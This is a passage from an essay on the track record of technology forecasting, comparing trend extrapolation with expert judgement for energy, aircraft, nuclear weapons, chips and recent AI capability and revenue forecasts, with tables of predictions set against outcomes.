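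The selection of technologies in this record makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped, because its cost had risen. This choice was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

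A trend can also slow without anyone changing course. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off near $35. Extrapolating each cost separately would predict this slowdown, which extrapolating the total cost would miss.

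### Forecasts that people published

A backtest evaluates a formula, but forecasters also choose what to forecast and which method to use. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked published forecasts against events and recorded nine features of each. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons doing better. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the original project covered 310 forecasts, and an extension to 1,055 again favoured numerical trends.

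A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects including technology, population and the economy. A forecast counted as right if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

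| Method | Forecasts checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess | n/a | 21% |

Quantitative trends clearly beat expert opinion and scenarios, but their lead over models could be luck. The figure for expert opinion is also less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of those forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion scored lower than a guess would. The test also can't show that any method beat guessing, because it could only rule out methods that were clearly worse.

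Mullins also found that forecasts of more than 20 years were right about as often as ten-year forecasts, whereas Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell with time. The allowance for error probably explains much of this. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as right, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine, so the longer forecasts could have much larger errors at the same hit rate.

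Accuracy also depends on the subject. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did, because the trends in those fields continued. Predicting which scientific breakthroughs will succeed commercially is much harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only four of 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's *Technology Review* passed $10 billion in sales, though that is a demanding standard.

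### Experts against models on energy costs

The fairest way to compare expert forecasts with trend extrapolation is to apply both to the same question at the same time. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) does this for six energy technologies. It compares actual costs in 2019 with past expert elicitations, in which specialists gave a range of probable costs instead of a single figure, and with forecasts produced from the same years using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

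According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The test was small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are always better.

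Experts may forecast costs better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much builders must customise it for each site. Researchers then convert those ratings into a rate of cost reduction, based on the record of similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method also suits new technologies that have no trend to extrapolate.

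For five of the six technologies, both the models and the experts expected costs to fall less than they did. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies, markets and social pressure. Past data could not reflect the effect of policies that governments had not yet adopted.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

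The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known projections of the world's energy use. For years, its main scenario showed the world adding about the same amount of solar capacity every year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's blog, describes how each new edition started from a higher level, because installations had grown, and then projected constant annual additions again. The 2018 edition showed annual additions falling steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

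The world added roughly 100 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2018 and 593 GW in 2024. Annual additions had grown 31% a year from about 6.5 GW in 2008, and extrapolating that growth from 2018 would have predicted about 515 GW for 2024. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, found that International Energy Agency outlooks from 1993 to 2022 were largely right about total energy demand but far too low on solar. Even in the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, annual solar additions peaked at 657 GW, in 2040.

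The IEA can reply that its main scenario was not a prediction. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* explains that the "stated policies" scenario follows from governments' current policy settings. The scenario is therefore a forecast conditional on those settings, but governments kept adopting new policies. Cheaper panels lowered the cost of supporting solar, which made further policies more likely. Assuming that policies will stay the same is also a forecast of what decision-makers will do, and it was a poor forecast for solar.

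The assumption about policy can't explain every error. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA's forecast of renewable additions in 2021 rose by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the agency had expected the pandemic to do more damage. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy-economy models also underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs.

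Solar growth has to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. In 2025 the IEA forecast that annual solar additions would drop from almost 600 GW that year to just over 500 GW in 2026, and would be about 540 GW by 2035 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). A forecast of flat annual additions will eventually be right, but a forecaster who has made that prediction every year since solar was tiny has given no information about when growth will level off.

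### American nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, supplying around half of its electricity. The trends supported this, as electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades and utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973. But in 2000 the country had 104 reactors, which supplied a fifth of its electricity.

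Slower growth in demand accounts for a factor of about three in the nearly tenfold miss. At 7% a year, electricity use would have risen about sixfold between 1973 and 2000. It only roughly doubled, because oil prices jumped in 1973 and people and companies began to use energy more carefully. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review which found that American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980 often missed this response.

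Utilities' choices account for the rest. Construction costs and interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. Orders had already stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame. The cost problem was visible for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were about threefold too low.

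The best-known economic model of utilities at the time would have misled a forecaster of nuclear power. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson had argued in 1962 that a utility whose regulator allows it a fixed return on its capital will invest too much, which favours expensive plants such as reactors. A forecaster who listed everyone who could delay a reactor would have done better. In 1971 a federal court had ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to examine each plant's environmental effects properly, and opponents could contest licences. Delay is costly for a utility that builds with borrowed money. The forecaster might also have noticed that the commission's job included promoting nuclear power, so its forecast was partly the stated position of an interested party. These facts would have justified a much lower forecast with a wider range, but they would not have enabled her to predict the oil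 shock.

### Faster passenger aircraft

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570. Extending that growth rate gives roughly 1,300 miles an hour for 1976, close to the speed of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service that year. This extrapolation is accurate for the record speed, but most airliners today cruise slightly more slowly than the 707 did.

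In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration, then sponsoring an American supersonic airliner, expected airlines to buy about 500 such aircraft by 1990. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and the project ended. Two years later the agency banned civil supersonic flights over American land. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, of which 14 carried paying passengers, for two state-owned airlines. The last one flew in 2003.

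An actor-centred forecast could have predicted this break years ahead, because the facts about the decision-makers were available. Airlines care about the cost of each seat, and because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 while carrying roughly a quarter as many people. Governments care about voters, and those under the flight path would hear a sonic boom. In 1964 the US aviation agency tested the public's reaction by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not live with the noise. A forecaster who asked in 1966 who would buy the aircraft, and who could stop it from flying over land, would have cut the estimate of 500 sharply.

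Physics and choice both helped break the trend in aircraft speed. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but supersonic flight was so expensive that almost nobody chose to pay for it. Extrapolating a performance record forecasts what somebody can build, but the number in use depends on buyers.

### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful". There were at most seven in 1975 and nine in 2025. By 1975 China had joined the first four, India had tested a device, and Israel is widely believed to have had weapons.

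Kennedy forecast an upward break in the trend in the number of nuclear-armed states, reasoning that more countries were becoming able to build a bomb and would therefore do so. Four countries had acquired nuclear weapons in the 18 years since 1945, and the same pace would have given between six and seven by 1975, almost exactly the real total. Extrapolation did worse over a longer period, since the early pace would have given about 18 nuclear-armed states by 2025, twice the true number.

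Looking at each country's motives would have lowered Kennedy's estimate. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, were American allies under American protection and had less need for their own. The later decisions that limited the spread of nuclear weapons would have been harder to predict. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly gone to war over Cuba five months before Kennedy's estimate, cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Sweden gave up its weapons research, and American pressure stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s.

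The words "unless we are successful" also make Kennedy's warning a conditional forecast, and he was trying to prevent what he described. Vanston observes in *Better forecasts* that good forecasts often fail to come true because decision-makers act on them. This makes warnings hard to score, since the predicted event can fail to happen after either a false alarm or a successful warning. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing one forecast for the case where governments act, another for the case where they don't, and the probability that they will act.

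### Moore's law as a shared plan

Forecasts can also come true because people act on them. In 1965, future Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The trend then held for decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews a test in which researchers fitted the trend to processors from 1970 to 2014. Every chip in their data for 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range.

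Chip companies partly made Moore's law hold by coordinating their plans. To double the number of transistors in the same area, they have to shrink each side of a transistor to about 70% of its former length (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). That requires new printing machines, chemicals and designs, which different companies develop over many years. These suppliers need to be ready at the same time, because nobody can use a product that arrives too early, and a supplier that is late loses its customers. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began publishing a roadmap of what each future generation would need and when, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. Planning for the roadmap's dates was then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no company could do better by choosing different dates while the others kept to the roadmap. The Next Wave (2011), a magazine of the US National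 Security Agency, remarked that Moore's observation had "come to set benchmarks".

The roadmap seems to have kept companies in step with a pace that the technology allowed. The trend had already run for more than 25 years when the industry wrote the first roadmap, and Nagy and colleagues found the same steady improvement, at slower rates, in beer and other products whose makers had no such plan. The roadmap also could not overcome physical limits. Editions from the early 2000s projected processors running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but chips at that speed would have overheated, and most have stayed below 6. Competition sometimes quickened the pace, as in the 1990s, when companies trying to beat the schedule moved from a new generation every three years to one every two.

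When a trend rests on shared expectations, the data look steady for as long as companies believe in it, so they give few warnings before it weakens. Watching the people involved can give better warning. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from more than 20 in the early 2000s to four by 2016, as each new factory became more expensive. The industry published its last roadmap of the old kind that year. With so few companies left, each could keep its plans private, and a common schedule had less to coordinate.

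### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique in economics is a general account of why a reliable pattern can fail when decisions change. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation measured under one policy may not hold under a new one, because people change their behaviour in response.

His best-known target was the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

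When people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation has 4% unemployment. A statistician who fits a line to such years will conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. But if the government aims for 6% every year, people come to expect it. Workers and companies build it into wages and prices, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. The statistician measured the past correctly, but the line depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and the policy changed that expectation.

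Wright's law, which links falling costs to growing production, raises the same problem. The data would look the same if costs fell for other reasons and lower prices then raised sales. A forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is right as long as production keeps growing at its old pace, but a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper does. The Second World War offers a test, because the American government ordered huge quantities of equipment regardless of cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer found that growing experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs. The difference between the explanations also matters for solar power once deployment slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's.

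Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, since those should change less than their behaviour does. This is actor-centred forecasting, and it requires finding out what people want, which is difficult. His critique is therefore a weak reason to abandon extrapolation when nobody is about to change the rules, but a strong reason to distrust it for predicting what a new rule would do.

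### Which trends decisions can break

Individual decisions are most likely to break trends that depend on few people. Supersonic airliners had a handful of possible buyers and needed the support of Congress, whereas one household's decision about solar panels has almost no effect on the growth of solar power.

Counting buyers isn't enough, though, because many buyers can share one constraint. Dozens of American utilities ordered reactors, but they all faced the same federal regulator, high interest rates and slowdown in demand, so they cancelled together. Solar manufacturers and customers are spread across many countries, and when one country cut its subsidies, others were often raising theirs.

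Decisions are also more likely to break a trend when each project is large and visible. A reactor takes about a decade to build, costs billions and stands in one place, so opponents can target it and its owner has many chances to cancel it. A solar panel is cheap and quick to install, so a mistake with one does little damage. The computing clusters behind the largest AI models are more like reactors than solar panels.

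A trend with many independent contributors is safer to extrapolate, but its pace can still change. Berkeley Lab estimated that onshore wind costs had recently fallen two to four times as much per doubling of capacity as they had over the long term, and warned against using older forecasts. A few people can also break a trend by speeding it up. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching cargo into space has fallen faster since about 2010, the year SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket. When a few companies control a trend, a forecaster should therefore widen her range in both directions, unless she knows something about what they intend.

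Forecasters can see decisions about large projects long before the results appear. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, but they kept finishing old orders, so the country's nuclear capacity grew until about 1990. Anyone extrapolating capacity would have seen a healthy trend for 15 years after utilities had nearly stopped ordering.

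## How well have trend extrapolation and judgement forecast AI progress so far?

AI forecasts have a much shorter record than forecasts of solar panels or reactors. Most AI forecasts that can now be checked cover the years since 2020, when language models improved very quickly, and most were too low. Some forecasters ignored the trend, but others extrapolated it and still predicted too little progress.

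### Bio Anchors, 2020

Cotra's biological anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, uses growth rates to calculate when AI might match people. Cotra forecast how fast developers' spending, the compute a dollar buys and algorithmic efficiency would each grow, and multiplied the three to get the growth of effective compute. She made several guesses, based on biology, of how much compute AI would need to match people. One was the compute of a human brain, and the most extreme was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them.

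GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that effective compute still had to grow by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. That would take about 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

John Crox found the faster rate in 2025, when he checked the forecast against Epoch AI's data. The table splits it into its parts. The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic progress.

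| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, so she roughly foresaw the data centre boom. She missed some growth in compute because she didn't account for training runs getting longer. But about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast, measured on a log scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

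Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress started from a trend measured by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers had worked directly on that narrow problem and could not do the same for a general AI that nobody had built. The unadjusted trend would have been closer to actual progress, though still far too slow. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image model was an easy task.

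Nobody can score Cotra's date until the AI it refers to exists. But Crox put the measured growth rates into the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The model gave 2043 with Davidson's original inputs and 2030 with the measured ones. Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's original date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late.

Cotra's range was also too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that she used single numbers for important inputs that should have been ranges. Varying the growth in algorithmic efficiency alone from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year would cut the time needed for a trillionfold increase from 21 years to 13. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithmic efficiency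 than on any other input.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method because he expected researchers to find a new kind of AI long before the existing kind succeeded. He seems to have been right that the forecast date was too late, but so far most of the progress has come from the existing kind. Reasoning models are the closest development to the break he expected.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and, along the way, many nearer events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what then happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest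 existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
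| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did worse, and their training may explain why. In geopolitics it is best to start from the base rate and expect little change, but that habit produces forecasts that are too low when a benchmark score is climbing fast. Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The superforecasters and experts were not pessimistic about technology in general. Both underestimated the 2024 price of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

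The tournament's organisers also tested two simple rules on the same questions, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results combine every subject in the tournament, so they are weaker evidence about AI, where only a handful of questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

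### 421 forecasts of 2025

The next test had a different group of forecasters, the readers of AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. The site asked them to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were young professionals in the field. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts and the outcomes Epoch AI reported.

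| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
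| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is the score of OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added several weeks after the survey opened.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and especially Cybench. Measured in log-odds, which make gains from different starting scores comparable, scores on Cybench and OSWorld both rose by about 2.1. The median forecaster expected a rise of 1.5 on OSWorld and only 1.1 on Cybench.

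Epoch AI found two likely causes of the miss in the explanations a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents did not extend the benchmark's trend and only remarked that the tasks were hard. Many also argued that developers would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny. This reasoning about developers' motives made the forecast worse. Someone could easily have argued the opposite, since a developer can also use a high score to impress customers who buy security software.

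People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because forecasters were given an outdated starting point. The $4.7 billion that the organisers supplied used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct starting point would have raised the median to about $22 billion and removed roughly half the error on a log scale. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

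Four other questions were about decisions by OpenAI, which rates the dangers of its own models. The organisers asked whether it would raise its rating in each of four areas during the year. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would score, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill. The fourth area was persuasion, to which the median forecaster gave 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that question had no answer.

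### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, and these groups give similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups of experts, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

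Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who changes their mind and when, but their answers can still be misinterpreted. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out that it had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest to reality. Someone certain that 23% would choose it, and that it would therefore lose, would give the same answer as someone who thought it had a 23% chance.

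Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and solving a few more problems can raise the score a lot. One reader noted that four earlier models had solved one problem each, and that these included three different problems.

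The panel's forecast of time horizons is more informative, because the two growth rates that METR's data support give clearly different forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

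At the old trend's rate of doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. The panellists' median forecast was almost exactly the 3.4 hours from the old trend, though they may not have done this calculation.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a panel member, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less.

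| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | see below | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | a range that included 5.7% | 5.7% |

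Todd forecast that frontier AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks may turn out too high. He also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so far it has.

He gives two reasons for his low benchmark forecasts. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast growth halfway between the old and new rates. He also read benchmark scores as percentages instead of log-odds, and so underestimated how fast low scores would climb. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts then improved. He chose which forecasts to score and graded them himself, but the benchmark and revenue numbers are easy to check.

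In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Formal validation could take several years, but the result surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that stature was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the seven by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted that AI would solve one, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

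### What company leaders predicted

AI company leaders have been more optimistic than any panel. *Introducing LEAP* collects several of their dated predictions, and others come from the press. The outcome for Musk's prediction comes from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that grades public predictions. The outcome for Amodei's forecast about code comes from *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a commentary from September 2025.

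| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI will probably be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive before January 2029 | Open |
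| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed; about 40% in September 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI may arrive in five to ten years | Open |

Todd finds that leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Under that rule, Amodei's forecast about code has until September 2026 to come true, and Musk's has until the end of 2027. The rule is hard to prove wrong because it allows a threefold range, and several of the predictions are too vague to say exactly when they came true.

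Even so, leaders are likely to be better informed than outsiders, because they see models months before release and know how much they are about to spend. They also benefit from sounding optimistic, since they need to attract investors and staff. A forecaster using their statements has to correct for this bias without discarding the information, and Todd's rule is a rough attempt to do that.

The miss about code also shows the limits of this inside knowledge. Amodei knew how well the next models would write software, but how much of the world's code they would write depended on thousands of other companies changing how they worked. In September 2025, AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use, about half its share of the code written.

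### When would AI match superforecasters?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems forecast by giving them 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as inflation expectations or the number of riots in a country, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The answers aren't known when the questions are asked, so no model can have memorised them. The institute scores all forecasters with a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

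On a podcast in October 2025, the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, estimated the date by extrapolating forecasting scores, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. The paper's fitted trend line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

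People who relied on judgement expected it later. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

In July 2026, four months ahead of the extrapolated date, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from Cassi AI. The difference between its score and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of that size would often appear by chance between equally good forecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15.

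The extrapolation was right partly by luck. It was based on models given simple prompts and no access to the news, whereas Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines several models. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such methods would probably outperform their extrapolation.

A second set of contests would have misled anyone who extrapolated it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the professionals' lead in each contest, in points per question:

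| Contest | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A straight line fitted to the first four contests shows the professionals' lead growing by about 3.5 points a quarter. Within a year, that lead had almost disappeared. Both series measure the same skill, but their trends ran in opposite directions in the summer of 2025.

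### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve a reply on their merits.

Its main criticism is that the institute collected the superforecasters' answers once, in July 2024, from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, and both practices raised accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two sets of answers. The institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

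The Metaculus results partly address this complaint, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led by a large margin. The 0.26-point lead in the summer contest has a p-value of 0.935. People still had the four highest individual scores, so an organisation that could hire exactly those four might prefer them to the machines.

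The other serious objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for half the questions, and GPT-4.5 submitted that exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market. Copying scores well because markets are accurate, but a system that only copies can't forecast questions that no market covers.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters improve on the market prices they are given. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 entrants, and none had beaten the given price by a statistically significant margin, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The objection that AI forecasters add little to the market price is therefore sound, but it applies to human forecasters too. Questions drawn from data series have no market price to copy, and on those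 AI had already matched superforecasters in May.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how well it handles other kinds. These include the conditional forecasts that anyone advising a government on whether to act needs, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

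### Was it the method or the boom?

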